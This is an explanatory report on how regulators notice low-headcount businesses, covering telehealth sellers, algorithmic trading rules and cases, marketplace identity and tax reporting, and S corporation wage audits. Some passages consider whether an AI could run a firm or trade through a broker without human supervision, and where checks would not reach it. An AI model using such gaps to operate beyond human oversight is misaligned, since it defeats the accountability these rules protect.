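The FDA said it sent its 30 letters mainly over claims that compounded drugs are the same as approved ones and branding that hides who made the product. None of the grounds it gave concerns staffing. The analysts Moon, Alkire and Close list Medvi among the companies that received the letters. In another letter from the same day, *Viv Health, Inc. dba VIV RX* (2026), the FDA says it reviewed that company's website in December 2025. A reviewer can see from a website what a company claims about its drugs, but not how many people are on its payroll. The FDA sent 25 more letters to telehealth companies in June 2026, again about marketing claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026).

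The branding violation is indirectly connected to thin staffing, because a company that outsources its production has to describe its products differently from one that makes them. The FDA objected to the impression that Medvi made the products itself, not to its use of an outside pharmacy.

A large staff did not keep Hims & Hers out of trouble either. The FTC sued the company in July 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*). The agency alleges that it disclosed customers' health data, signed them up for subscriptions that were hard to cancel and bypassed real-time consultations with doctors (Perrone, 2026, *Telehealth companies keep exposing their customers' medical data. What should they do?*). Hims & Hers disputes the claims and calls them an attempt to generate headlines.

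Federal agencies have acted against a telehealth company with two employees and another with 2,442, in both cases over how the companies treated customers. This compares only two companies and two agencies, and the stated grounds may leave out whatever first drew an official's attention. But if having almost no employees had mattered much to the agencies, it would probably have shown up in Medvi's case, and the stated grounds don't mention it.

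The closest thing to an official complaint about staff numbers came in the FTC's case against NextMed, another seller of weight-loss programmes. The FTC accused the company of hiding costs and using fake testimonials, among other things. According to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), it also alleged that NextMed had too few customer-service staff, which delayed cancellations. The FTC approved a final order against the company and its two founders in December 2025. Its concern was that customers couldn't get out of their subscriptions, so it would have had no such complaint about a company that used software to handle cancellations promptly, however few people that company employed.

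The customer who sued OpenLoop said in the complaint that Medvi had "no publicly available information regarding its ownership or management". This concerns who ran the company rather than how many people worked there, and it is closer to what banks look for in shell companies. Once Medvi was in court over The Offer's invoices, Gallagher had to identify himself as its owner and testify about its finances.

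Medvi's headcount did attract press attention, because two employees and a $1.8 billion forecast made a good story. Gallagher chose to tell that story, and a firm that wanted to stay unnoticed would not have done so. But Siuksta, Futurism and the FDA had all found fault with Medvi before the profile appeared, using only its text messages and website.

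## How are trading firms with few staff supervised?

Trading firms are a better test than telehealth sellers like Medvi of whether authorities knowingly tolerate high revenue from few people. A trading firm that connects directly to a stock exchange usually needs a licence first, so its regulator knows from the start that software makes most of its trades. A telehealth seller can start selling through a website, and regulators may not look at it until later.

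An algorithmic trading firm writes programs that decide what to buy and sell, when, and at what price. Some are market makers. A market maker might offer to buy a share at $10.00 and sell it at $10.01, and it keeps the cent if it completes both trades before the price moves. Others mainly bet their own money on where prices will go, and the largest firms do both.

Neither business has to add staff in proportion to how much it trades. Suppose a program earns one cent for every $100 it trades. It makes $100,000 on a day when it trades $1 billion, and $1 million on a day when it trades $10 billion. The firm needs more capital, computers and market data for the busier day, but it can use the same program and staff. Volatile prices can also raise revenue by giving these firms more chances to profit. Trading firms other than banks took in $114 billion in 2025, 45% more than the year before, according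 to Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026).

### Revenue and headcount in 2025

Jane Street, an American firm, had $39.6 billion in net trading revenue in 2025, more than the bank JPMorgan made from trading. Sen, who reported the figure for Reuters in April 2026, gives its headcount as 3,500. Both numbers cover the whole group, so revenue per employee was about $11.3 million. Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s Pay Pool More Than Doubled to $9.4 Billion in 2025* (2026) reports average pay of $2.68 million per employee, which also implies a headcount of 3,500. But some of the firm's gains came from the rising value of its stakes in start-ups such as Anthropic and had little to do with algorithms.

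Hudson River Trading, a competitor, took in about $12.3 billion. Sen doesn't give the firm's headcount, and using one from another year or from only one of its companies would give a misleading figure for revenue per employee.

XTX Markets, a British firm, had £3.93 billion in revenue in 2025. Chmiel (2026) explains in *XTX Markets Revenue Rises 43% to £3.93 Billion in 2025* that this is the combined revenue of three companies, and that all 127 employees work for one of them, XTX Markets Technologies. That company took in £3.02 billion, or £23.8 million per employee, compared with £31 million if the combined revenue is used. It spent less than 2% of its revenue on wages.

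Even £23.8 million is hard to interpret, because XTX Markets Technologies earns its money from fees that the group's trading companies pay it for intellectual property. Its revenue therefore depends on how the group divides income among its companies. The group also spends heavily on machines and plans to invest €1 billion in a data-centre complex in Finland.

Medvi's $200 million per employee was far higher than any of these figures. The trading firms show that a business can openly earn millions of dollars per employee, but they all have a payroll, and Jane Street's is large.

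### American rules

In the United States, a firm that wants to send orders directly to a stock exchange must register as a broker-dealer with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or go through a firm that has. The SEC's Market Access Rule, in force since 2011, requires broker-dealers to check every order before it reaches the exchange. Their systems must block any order that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that appear to be duplicates or have an implausible price or size.

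The broker-dealer generally has to control these checks itself and can't rely on a customer's own software. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders under the broker's name without any such checks. Surveillance staff must also receive immediate reports of completed trades. The broker-dealer must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

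In 2017, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees broker-dealers, began requiring the people responsible for trading algorithms to register as securities traders, which involves passing an exam. The rule covers anyone at a member firm who is primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing an algorithm that trades shares, and anyone who supervises that work from day to day. FINRA did not expect every programmer on a team to register, so a small firm might need only one or two registered people.

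A FINRA member firm normally needs at least two registered principals, the people who supervise its business. FINRA makes an exception for a firm with only one person, but not for a firm with no people.

Regulators can also trace a firm's orders from origin to execution or cancellation in the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database to which broker-dealers report their orders.

### European rules

The European Union's rules focus more on staff. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, has applied since 2018, and a technical standard under it covers firms that trade by algorithm. These firms must test an algorithm away from the live market, and someone designated by senior management must approve its release. They must also have a kill switch that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

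While an algorithm is trading, the trader in charge of it and a separate risk-control team must monitor it in real time. The firm must review its systems every year and test whether they can handle twice the busiest trading of the previous six months.

The standard also requires a firm to employ enough people with the skills to manage its algorithms. This is the closest these rules come to a minimum headcount, but it sets no number and isn't tied to revenue. Compliance staff must understand at least in general how the algorithms work, and must always be able to reach someone who can use the kill switch. A firm may buy its software from others but remains responsible for it. A firm where nobody understood the systems would break the standard even if its trading had caused no trouble.

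Britain kept similar rules after it left the EU, and its Financial Conduct Authority regulates XTX's two trading companies. British firms must also certify every year that the people who approve or monitor their trading algorithms are fit to do so.

### Regulation AT

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, proposed its own rules for automated trading in 2015, called Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). The rules would have required more firms that traded futures with their own money to register. These firms would also have had to test their algorithms, limit their orders and keep their source code where the CFTC and the Justice Department could inspect it without a subpoena.

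The source code provision caused the most opposition. Trading firms regarded their code as their most valuable property and feared that a leak from the government would expose it to competitors. In 2016 the CFTC offered a narrower version, which applied the registration requirement only to firms above a certain trading volume and gave the commissioners more control over requests for code. The new version still let the agency obtain code without a subpoena, and critics also thought the rules were too detailed and would cost too much.

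The CFTC withdrew the proposal in June 2020. Six months later it adopted three short principles that require exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruption from electronic trading. Some firms that trade futures with their own money therefore still don't have to register with the CFTC. This gap exists because the industry and the CFTC disagreed about code and cost, not because the CFTC decided that such firms needed no supervision.

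### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares in 2012, with more than a thousand employees. On August 1 that year, a mistake in installing software cost it over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC described the incident in an October 2013 order.

Knight was adding code to the system that sent its orders to exchanges so that the firm could take part in a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code had to go onto eight servers, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained an old program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a large order into small ones and sent them until the large order was filled. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted completed trades, so Power Peg would no longer stop when the large order was filled.

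The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When the market opened, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started the old program. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made about four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which made Power Peg run on those servers too.

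Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Strange prices and trading volumes were visible across the market within minutes, so no inspector had to discover the problem. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check on orders just before they went to the exchanges. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not linked the limit to anything that could block orders. The SEC also criticised Knight's procedures for installing code and responding to emergencies, and found that its chief executive's yearly certification did not state what the Market Access Rule required. Knight paid $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, in the SEC's first case under the rule.

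One of these criticisms does concern staffing, since a second technician might have noticed the missing code. Knight had plenty of employees who could have checked for it, but it hadn't told any of them to.

### Jane Street in India

India's action against Jane Street began with press reports about a lawsuit in New York. In the 2024 suit, Jane Street accused a competitor, Millennium, of using its secret trading strategy, and that April reporters revealed that the strategy involved Indian options. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) read the reports and began to examine Jane Street's trades. *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), published by the National Stock Exchange of India, sets out what SEBI believes it found.

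The case concerns Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares. An option's value depends on the index's level, and a put option gains when the index falls. SEBI converted the options into equivalent amounts of shares and found that options trading on January 17, 2024 was 353 times as large as trading in the shares themselves. A firm that could move the share prices might therefore lose a little on shares and gain much more on options.

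SEBI alleges that Jane Street supported the Bank Nifty index one morning by buying bank shares and futures worth 43.7 billion rupees, about $515 million at the mid-2025 exchange rate. At the same time, it built an options position more than seven times as large that would profit if the index fell. In the afternoon it sold almost all the shares and futures, and the index dropped. Jane Street made 7.35 billion rupees, or about $87 million, on Bank Nifty options that day.

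SEBI says the firm used the same method on 14 other days. On three more days, it allegedly traded heavily near the end of the session to move the closing level of the index, which determines what expiring options pay. In February 2025 the National Stock Exchange, on SEBI's instructions, warned Jane Street to stop, but SEBI alleges the firm did the same on three days that May with a different index.

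On July 3, 2025, SEBI barred four Jane Street companies from the Indian market until they deposited 48.4 billion rupees in alleged unlawful gains. Fortune (2025) put this sum at $570 million, and the firm's total trading gains in India at $4.3 billion over slightly more than two years. The order was provisional, and SEBI issued it without first hearing the firm's reply to the charges.

SEBI wrote that trading profits alone are "certainly not an indication of any illegality", but it used them to decide which of Jane Street's trading days to examine first. It ranked the days by the firm's profit from Bank Nifty options and started with the top 30. Its order mentions the firm's headcount, then more than 2,600, only as background.

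### Jane Street's defence and the tribunal

Jane Street denies manipulation and has appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal. Its lawyer, Darius Khambata, told the tribunal that the bank shares had sometimes risen while Jane Street was selling, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026).

SEBI's figures don't rule out this argument. For ICICI Bank shares, SEBI added up how far the price of each Jane Street purchase that morning was above or below the price of the previous trade. The total was plus 1,653 rupees, on a share that cost about 990 rupees. Everyone else's trades totalled minus 1,659 rupees, so the price fell by about six rupees. The figures show that Jane Street was buying aggressively, but any buyer who keeps accepting the sellers' price would have a large positive total. They don't show what the price would have been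 without Jane Street.

Jane Street also argues that two earlier inquiries, by the National Stock Exchange in November 2024 and by SEBI's own surveillance department a month later, found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). According to Jane Street, the department proposed that "the matter may not be pursued further" (Reuters, 2025). Both inquiries were limited to trades up to April 2024, so neither covered the last six of the 18 days in SEBI's main analysis or the trades in May 2025.

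SEBI and Khambata also disagree about what revived the case. SEBI says in its order that it set up a new team in December 2024 after noticing unusual price swings on days when options expired, and the very large risks some firms were taking. Khambata says a complaint led to the new team, and has asked to see that complaint.

In October 2026 SEBI told the tribunal that Jane Street already had enough material and should explain its trades, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026). Jane Street wants full order records, including who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI says it removed those names because it doesn't accuse anyone of colluding with the firm. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that on October 21 the tribunal reserved its decision on the documents. The tribunal appears not to have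 ruled on them since, and it has not yet decided whether Jane Street manipulated the index.

The trading ban lapsed in July 2025, after Jane Street put the money into an escrow account. The exchanges must keep monitoring the firm until the investigation ends, according to the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI directions in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). By October 2026, Jane Street had still not resumed trading in India. It also faces tax demands on its Indian profits and may try to resolve them under India's tax treaty with Singapore, according to India Briefing's *Jane Street India Tax Dispute* (2026).

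### Is this toleration?

Regulators accept high revenue per employee in this industry, and they license firms knowing that software does the trading. Neither Knight nor Jane Street got into trouble for having too few people. Even in its order against Jane Street, SEBI wrote that genuine arbitrage, hedging and bets on the market's direction are well accepted.

Regulators can be relaxed about headcount because they have many other ways to supervise these firms. SEBI could reconstruct Jane Street's trades to the second more than a year after they were made. It first linked the group's companies in India through the janestreet.com email addresses on their account applications. It also knew whom to ask when it wanted an explanation.

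There are also few such firms to watch. SEBI had 11,219 registered foreign investors in March 2024, and only about 280 of them (2.5%) traded by algorithm. A regulator can study 280 firms one at a time, but the IRS could not do that with 30 million businesses that have no payroll.

An AI-run firm that wanted to become a broker-dealer would need people to register, pass exams and sign certifications. These people might not understand or control the system, but they would be answerable for it, and a regulator could question them about how it worked. Trading firms therefore show that authorities tolerate automation under supervision, which is far from showing that they would tolerate an AI running a firm unsupervised.

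### Trading your own money through a broker

Much of this supervision doesn't apply directly to someone who trades only their own money through a broker. American law requires dealers to register, but generally not people who trade just for themselves. In 2024 the SEC adopted a rule that would have counted more firms trading on their own account as dealers, but a federal court in Texas struck it down that November, and the SEC later dropped its appeal. The EU also exempts many people who trade for themselves, though not those who use high-frequency methods.

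The broker still has to identify the customer and apply its own limits to the customer's orders. But the broker's chief executive certifies only the broker's controls, and nobody has to register as the designer of the customer's algorithm. If an AI system chose the trades, the broker would see an account holder and a stream of orders, much as it does with any other automated customer.

Anyone whose trades in American shares and options reach $20 million in a day or $200 million in a month must generally identify themselves to the SEC as a large trader. Buying and selling $1 million of shares ten times in a day would be enough. The SEC gives the trader an identification number, which brokers attach to the trader's records. The thresholds are the same for a person with no employees as for a bank.

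India has gone further with small investors by requiring tags on orders their programs place automatically. The securities regulator, SEBI, issued the rules in February 2025 and planned to phase them in by April 2026. An investor whose program sends more than ten orders a second must also register it with the exchange through a broker. This is one of the few cases where an authority asks directly whether software is placing the orders, though the tag doesn't show whether a person chose the strategy.

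Small firms can also attract regulators' attention through their trades. In September 2026 SEBI acted against two little-known related companies, Prrsaar Sampada and Chaubara Eats. They allegedly used futures trades to distort the prices of less heavily traded shares and profit from options, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026).

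Authorities can take years to act against a trader with no staff. Navinder Sarao traded American futures with his own money from his parents' house in west London, using software to place large orders that he intended to cancel before anyone could accept them. These orders misled other traders about demand. The exchange questioned him about his orders as early as 2010, but US authorities didn't charge him until 2015, after a whistleblower had studied the market data. He pleaded guilty in 2016 and admitted to at least $12.8 million in illegal gains. Sarao had made millions of dollars over several years without staff, and the authorities caught him because of his orders.

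## What gets an automated online shop noticed?

Unlike a broker-dealer, an online shop usually needs no licence from a specialist regulator to start trading. But it depends on other companies to deliver its goods and collect its payments, and together those companies can see most of what it does.

Suppose one person runs a shop that sells a $25 desk lamp on a marketplace such as Amazon. The shop uses drop shipping, which means a supplier keeps the lamps in stock and sends each order straight to the buyer. Pricing software adjusts the shop's price based on competitors' prices, and other software sets the bids for advertisements in the marketplace's search results.

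When a customer orders a lamp, the marketplace records the buyer, the price and the promised delivery date, and a payment company charges the customer's card. The shop's software passes the order to the supplier, who learns the customer's address but not usually what the customer paid. The carrier sees only a parcel and an address, and the marketplace can see from the carrier's tracking data whether the lamp arrived on time. Every week or two the marketplace pays the shop for a batch of orders, minus fees, so the shop's bank sees one deposit instead of dozens of sales. If the lamp doesn't arrive, the customer can complain to the marketplace or ask the bank that issued the card to take the money back.

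The marketplace has the fullest record of the order, but that record doesn't show how many people the shop employs, or whether the owner or a program chose to sell lamps. If the shop sold through its own website, the payment company would have the best record of its sales. Outsiders might still see its advertisements, as they saw Medvi's.

### Checks on who the seller is

The INFORM Consumers Act, a US law in force since June 2023, requires marketplaces to verify their "high-volume" sellers. According to the FTC, which enforces the Act alongside the states, a seller is high-volume once it has made at least 200 sales and $5,000 in gross revenue on one marketplace within twelve months. Only sales of new or unused consumer goods count, and only if the marketplace or its payment processor handled the payment.

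The marketplace then has ten days to collect the seller's bank details, tax number, email address and phone number, and ten more to verify them. A company must also provide either an identity document for someone acting on its behalf or an official record, such as a tax document, showing the company's name and address. If a seller still hasn't supplied the information ten days after a warning, the marketplace must suspend its sales.

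A company can therefore satisfy the Act without anyone showing a passport. But marketplaces may ask for more, because the Act is, as the FTC tells sellers, "a floor, not a ceiling." Amazon, for example, may ask a new seller's representative to show identification on a video call.

A marketplace must show buyers the name, address and contact details of any high-volume seller whose revenue there reaches $20,000 a year, although people who sell from home can keep their street address private. If a different business supplied the product, the marketplace must identify that business to any buyer who asks. This rule implies that Congress expected some lawful sellers to hold no stock of their own.

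Penalties under the Act apply to marketplaces and can now reach $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Wiley's *Amidst Scrutiny of E-Commerce Platforms, FTC Brings First INFORM Consumers Act Case*. The first case under the Act was against the online marketplace Temu, which agreed to pay $2 million, according to the Justice Department's *Temu Agrees to $2M Civil Penalty and Injunction* (2025).

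The European Union's Digital Services Act sets no minimum number of sales before a marketplace must identify a trader. Under Article 30, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the marketplace must obtain the trader's details before the trader can offer anything to EU consumers. These include contact details, an identity document, a payment account, any trade register number and a promise to sell only lawful products. The marketplace must make "best efforts" to check them, using official databases or supporting documents, and must suspend a trader who doesn't correct false or incomplete information.

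Neither law requires a marketplace to ask about employees. Both concern marketplaces, so they don't cover a shop that sells only through its own website.

A marketplace can also collect the right documents and still fail to stop a bad seller. In July 2026 the EU fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to assess and reduce the risk of illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Flagged products sometimes stayed on sale for weeks, and sellers that AliExpress had penalised could keep trading (JURIST, *European Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission examined staffing levels at AliExpress, not at the shops that sold through it. AliExpress has reportedly said it will appeal (Lewis Silkin, *European Commission fines AliExpress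 a record €550 million*, 2026).

### Sales reports to tax authorities

Tax authorities receive sales figures from marketplaces and payment companies as well as from the shops themselves. In the United States, these companies report card, payment-app and marketplace payments on Form 1099-K, according to the IRS's *Form 1099-K FAQs* (2025). A marketplace or payment app must file the form if it handles more than $20,000 for a seller in more than 200 transactions in a year. There is no minimum for card payments that a shop accepts through its own merchant account. Congress voted for a much lower threshold for marketplaces and payment apps in 2021 but restored the old one in 2025 (IRS, October 2025).

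The EU's equivalent is a directive known as DAC7. It requires platforms to report sellers' identities and turnover to the tax authorities, according to *DAC7 for sellers* by the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority. Platforms can leave out a seller of goods who makes fewer than 30 sales and takes no more than €2,000 in the year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Complying With EU’s DAC7 Reporting Directive*. They must report a seller who passes either limit, whereas an American marketplace files a 1099-K only for a seller who passes both US limits.

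DAC7 covers platforms that connect buyers with sellers. It does not cover companies that only process payments, such as Stripe and PayPal, according to *DAC7*, a guide by the tax software company Fonoa. A European shop with its own website may therefore produce no DAC7 report, while an American one would usually still generate a 1099-K.

When the IRS compares a shop's 1099-K with its tax return, it may find differences even if the shop reported its income correctly, because the form shows gross payments, before fees and refunds are subtracted.

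### Ten lamps a day

The table shows when the lamp shop would cross each American threshold if it opened on January 1 and sold ten $25 lamps a day, or $250 in daily sales. It also shows when a similar shop in the EU, charging €25 a lamp, would cross the European thresholds.

| Date | Sales so far | What applies |
|---|---|---|
| Before opening | None | The EU marketplace must obtain and check the trader's details (Article 30) |
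| January 3 | 30 lamps, €750 | The EU marketplace must report the shop's sales for the year (DAC7) |
| January 20 | 200 lamps, $5,000 | The shop becomes a high-volume seller (INFORM Act) |
| February 9 | 400 lamps, $10,000 | The US marketplace's last day to finish verifying the shop (INFORM Act) |
| March 21 | 800 lamps, $20,000 | Buyers must be able to see the shop's name and contact details (INFORM Act) |
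| March 22 | 810 lamps, $20,250 | The US marketplace must report the shop's sales for the year (Form 1099-K) |

The shop crosses every threshold within three months, although it is still a small business. Its full-year sales would be $91,250, about one and a half times the average for American firms without employees. The tax authorities would learn of those sales later than the marketplace would, because platforms report them early in the following year.

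### Companies that sold "automated" shops

The FTC has sued several companies that sold automated shops, so some of the best-documented shops are ones that failed. Customers typically paid tens of thousands of dollars for a shop on Amazon or Walmart that the seller promised to set up and run.

Click Profit charged a management fee of at least $45,000, plus thousands more for stock, according to the FTC's complaint of March 2025. It promised "passive income" from an AI-powered system and claimed affiliations with Nike and Disney. Its advertisements described a $5 million supercomputer that found the most profitable products, according to Entrepreneur's *‘Passive Income’ Amazon AI ‘Scheme’ Allegedly Scammed Customers*. The FTC alleged that neither the AI technology nor the partnerships existed. More than a fifth of Click Profit's Amazon shops earned nothing after Amazon's fees, and another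 third had less than $2,500 in lifetime sales.

Other companies made similar promises. The FTC alleged that Automators AI offered shops supposedly powered by AI, along with lessons in running them, but that most clients lost significant amounts of money. It also alleged that Ascend Ecom advertised "cutting edge" AI tools that would bring in thousands of dollars a month, and that FBA Machine guaranteed an income from shops that used AI software.

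| Company | FTC sued in | Alleged cost to customers | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automators AI | 2023 | Millions of dollars | $21.8 million |
| FBA Machine | 2024 | Over $15 million | $15.7 million |
| Ascend Ecom | 2024 | At least $25 million | $25 million |
| Click Profit | 2025 | At least $14 million | $20.9 million |

The estimate of Click Profit's cost to customers comes from PPC Land's *FTC settles with e-commerce scheme operators in massive fraud case*. The judgment figure for Click Profit is the sum of two judgments that the FTC announced. All four cases ended in settlements. The defendants handed over assets but couldn't pay in full, so the settlements suspended part of each judgment. Nearly all the defendants also accepted permanent bans on selling business opportunities. The defendants in one of the Click Profit orders, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's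 *Stipulated Final Order* (2025), neither admit nor deny the allegations.

The FTC announced that it had also stopped Ecom Genie, which it accused of taking more than $12 million by falsely promising returns from online shops. The FTC (2025) reported that Steven Mayer and companies associated with him later agreed to hand over cash, real estate and other property.

These cases were about false earnings claims, not automation. The Click Profit orders prohibit the defendants from selling business opportunities and from lying about earnings, partnerships or their use of AI, but the terms the FTC announced don't ban automated shops in general. The complaint also alleged that the advertised technology didn't exist. Customers who had received profitable automated shops would have had little reason to complain.

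### Suspensions and disputed charges

Before the FTC sued Click Profit, Amazon had blocked, suspended or terminated about 95% of the company's shops for breaking Amazon's seller policies, according to the complaint. Amazon and Walmart also routinely suspended the shops that Automators AI ran for its clients.

If Amazon stopped 95% of Click Profit's shops and at least 53% of the shops had less than $2,500 in sales, at least 48% were both stopped and under $2,500. Amazon was therefore stopping shops well below the $5,000 in sales at which the INFORM Act applies. But some may have sold so little because Amazon blocked them early. One company ran all of these shops, allegedly as part of a fraud, so the 95% figure doesn't show how often Amazon suspends automated shops in general.

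Amazon's published standards allow few mistakes. Sellers must keep their order defect rate below 1%. This is the share of orders that lead to negative feedback, a claim under Amazon's guarantee or a disputed card charge. Amazon usually measures it over 60 days, in which the lamp shop would have 600 orders, so six bad ones would put its account at risk. Sellers who ship their own orders must also send fewer than 4% of them late and cancel fewer than 2.5%.

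Amazon permits drop shipping, but only if the shop appears as the seller on the packing slip and invoice and takes responsibility for returns. A shop can't, for example, buy a lamp from another online retailer and have it arrive in that retailer's packaging. A customer who received such a parcel might well report it to Amazon.

Payment companies watch disputed charges because they bear the loss if a customer's bank reverses a charge and the shop can't repay it. Stripe's guidance describes a dispute rate above 0.75% as generally excessive. The lamp shop has about 300 orders a month, so three disputes in a month would bring its rate to about 1%. A worried payment company can hold back some of a shop's money or close its account. It may also react to a sudden rise in refunds, although payment companies seldom publish a limit for those.

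For a very small shop, the limits set by its own payment company matter much more than the card networks' programmes. Mastercard's starts at 100 disputed charges in a month, if they equal at least 1.5% of the previous month's transactions. A third of the lamp shop's customers would have to dispute their charges before Mastercard's programme applied. Visa's programme counts disputes and reports of fraud together and has a minimum of 1,500 a month.

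Having no staff can indirectly cause a shop to exceed these limits. If the supplier runs out of lamps and the shop's software keeps selling them, late orders and complaints will build up until somebody notices, and an employee might have noticed sooner. But Amazon would count the late orders the same way if the shop had fifty employees.

### Small shops and early checks

A shop without staff is therefore more likely to be examined than the low rate of tax audits suggests. A marketplace may look more closely at a seller if its sales pass a threshold, its documents don't match its account, or customers complain or dispute charges. Any of these can happen within weeks of opening, while a tax audit comes much later, if at all.

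However, a marketplace's check doesn't automatically bring a shop to the government's attention. Marketplaces generally can't use information collected solely to comply with the INFORM Act for any other purpose. Under Article 30, they must publish some of a trader's details but can share the rest only where the law requires it. The yearly tax reports include names and sales but not a marketplace's suspicions. Amazon could therefore close a shop for late deliveries without any official looking into who ran it.

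## Does a tax return without wages lead to an audit?

American tax law doesn't generally require a business to pay wages, so most firms can legally leave the wage lines of a tax return blank. The main exception is the S corporation, whose profit goes on its shareholders' own tax returns. A shareholder who does more than minor work for an S corporation must receive reasonable pay for it. If the company reports a large profit but no pay for the person who runs it, the missing wage may be a tax violation, and some IRS staff look for this.

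### How a missing wage saves tax

In the United States, a company and its worker each pay half of the Social Security and Medicare taxes on wages, known together as payroll taxes. The total is normally 15.3% of the wage, the same rate that Taxgirl gives for self-employment tax, which people who work for themselves pay. No payroll tax is due on profit that an S corporation distributes to its shareholders, but they owe income tax whether they receive the money as wages or as a distribution.

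Suppose a web designer is the only shareholder and only worker of an S corporation that makes $150,000 a year before paying her. Hiring someone else to do her job would cost $90,000.

| | She takes a $90,000 wage | She takes no wage |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before her pay | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Company's half of the payroll tax | $6,885 | $0 |
| Her half of the payroll tax | $6,885 | $0 |
| Left to pay out as a distribution | $53,115 | $150,000 |
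| Total payroll tax | $13,770 | $0 |

She avoids $13,770 in tax by taking no wage. The IRS can reclassify her distributions as wages, up to the reasonable value of her work, and collect the tax from the company. It considers her experience, duties and hours, and what similar businesses pay for the same services. It would have no reason to reclassify the other $53,115, because the rule covers only pay for work.

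If the designer were a sole proprietor, she would owe about $21,000 in self-employment tax, which applies to nearly all of the profit. Owners can therefore lower their taxes by choosing S corporation status, and lower them further by paying themselves lower wages.

### David Watson's salary

The leading case on how much salary is enough is *David E. Watson, P.C. v. United States of America* (2012), decided by the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Watson, an accountant in Iowa, was the only shareholder, officer and employee of an S corporation that owned a quarter of an accounting firm. The corporation paid him a salary of $24,000 a year in 2002 and 2003. It received $203,651 in profit from the accounting firm in 2002 and $175,470 in 2003, and passed on to him whatever remained after expenses.

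An IRS engineer who specialised in pay disputes valued Watson's work at $91,044. He started with surveys in which directors with no ownership stake in similar firms earned about $70,000. Owners billed clients at rates a third higher, so he raised the figure to $93,000 and then subtracted untaxed benefits. He had earlier valued the work at no less than $184,876, but he lowered that estimate after finding mistakes and learning more about Watson's job.

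Watson's company argued that no law sets a minimum salary and that it had intended to pay him only $24,000. The court looked instead at whether the payments to him were really for his work, and upheld the finding that the company had understated his wages by $67,044 a year. The company owed $23,431 in tax, penalties and interest, which is a modest sum given that the case took an investigation, a trial with an expert witness and an appeal.

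Owners who took no wage have also lost in court. The Tax Adviser (2013) describes Glass Blocks Unlimited, whose sole shareholder worked more than 40 hours a week and did most of the jobs in the company. The company paid him $62,488 over two years and reported none of it as wages. The Tax Court held that the payments were wages, according to the IRS's *S corporation employees, shareholders and corporate officers*.

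In another case, a veterinarian named Sadanaga had a full-time job elsewhere, and his company argued that his employer had already paid the maximum employment taxes for him. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the Tax Court still ruled for the IRS because he did substantial work for his own company.

### The inspector general's 2021 audit

These cases show what the IRS can do once it looks at an owner's pay. *Efforts to Address the Compliance Risk of Underreporting of S Corporation Officers’ Compensation* (2021) examines how often it looks. The report is from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS.

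About 49.5% of S corporations reported no officer compensation, meaning wages for the people who run the company. For tax years 2015 to 2017, companies with one shareholder and no officer compensation filed 4.4 million returns, or nearly 1.5 million a year. These made up 30% of all S corporation returns.

Field examinations, in which an IRS agent goes through a company's records, were rare. From fiscal year 2017 to 2019, the IRS examined 31,691 of almost 14.8 million S corporation returns this way, or 0.2%.

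TIGTA then searched for returns with one shareholder, no officer compensation and a profit above $100,000 that the IRS had not selected for a field examination. It found 266,095 such returns over three years. These companies made $108 billion in profit, about $406,000 per return, and distributed $69 billion to their owners. TIGTA estimated that nearly $25 billion of this should have been wages and that the companies may have avoided about $3.3 billion in payroll tax.

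To get this estimate, TIGTA assumed that the owners should have earned about as much as officers at companies with similar profits in the same industry. The IRS objected that companies often report the wrong industry and that officers' pay varies widely. TIGTA accepted that its figures gave only a sense of the problem's possible size.

Some of the 266,095 returns may have been correct, because an owner who only invests in a company doesn't have to be paid a wage. But TIGTA judged that 219,600 of them came from industries where the owner probably did real work, such as construction, law, medicine and restaurants.

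Many companies in those industries have employees. A restaurant with fifteen waiters and an unpaid owner would match TIGTA's search, and so would a software company with no payroll. The 266,095 returns are therefore evidence about owners who take no wage, but they don't show how many companies had no staff.

TIGTA's figures also don't show how often the IRS audits such companies. TIGTA chose returns that the IRS had not examined, so none of the 266,095 could have had a field examination. Calculating an audit rate would also require the number of similar returns that the IRS did examine, which TIGTA did not report.

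### When examiners had the company in front of them

TIGTA also checked whether examiners considered officer compensation during examinations. It reviewed 3,172 closed cases in which the company had one shareholder, no officer compensation and at least $250,000 in gross receipts. These companies met the IRS's own criteria for high risk. In 1,406 cases, or 44%, TIGTA found no record that anyone had considered the owner's pay.

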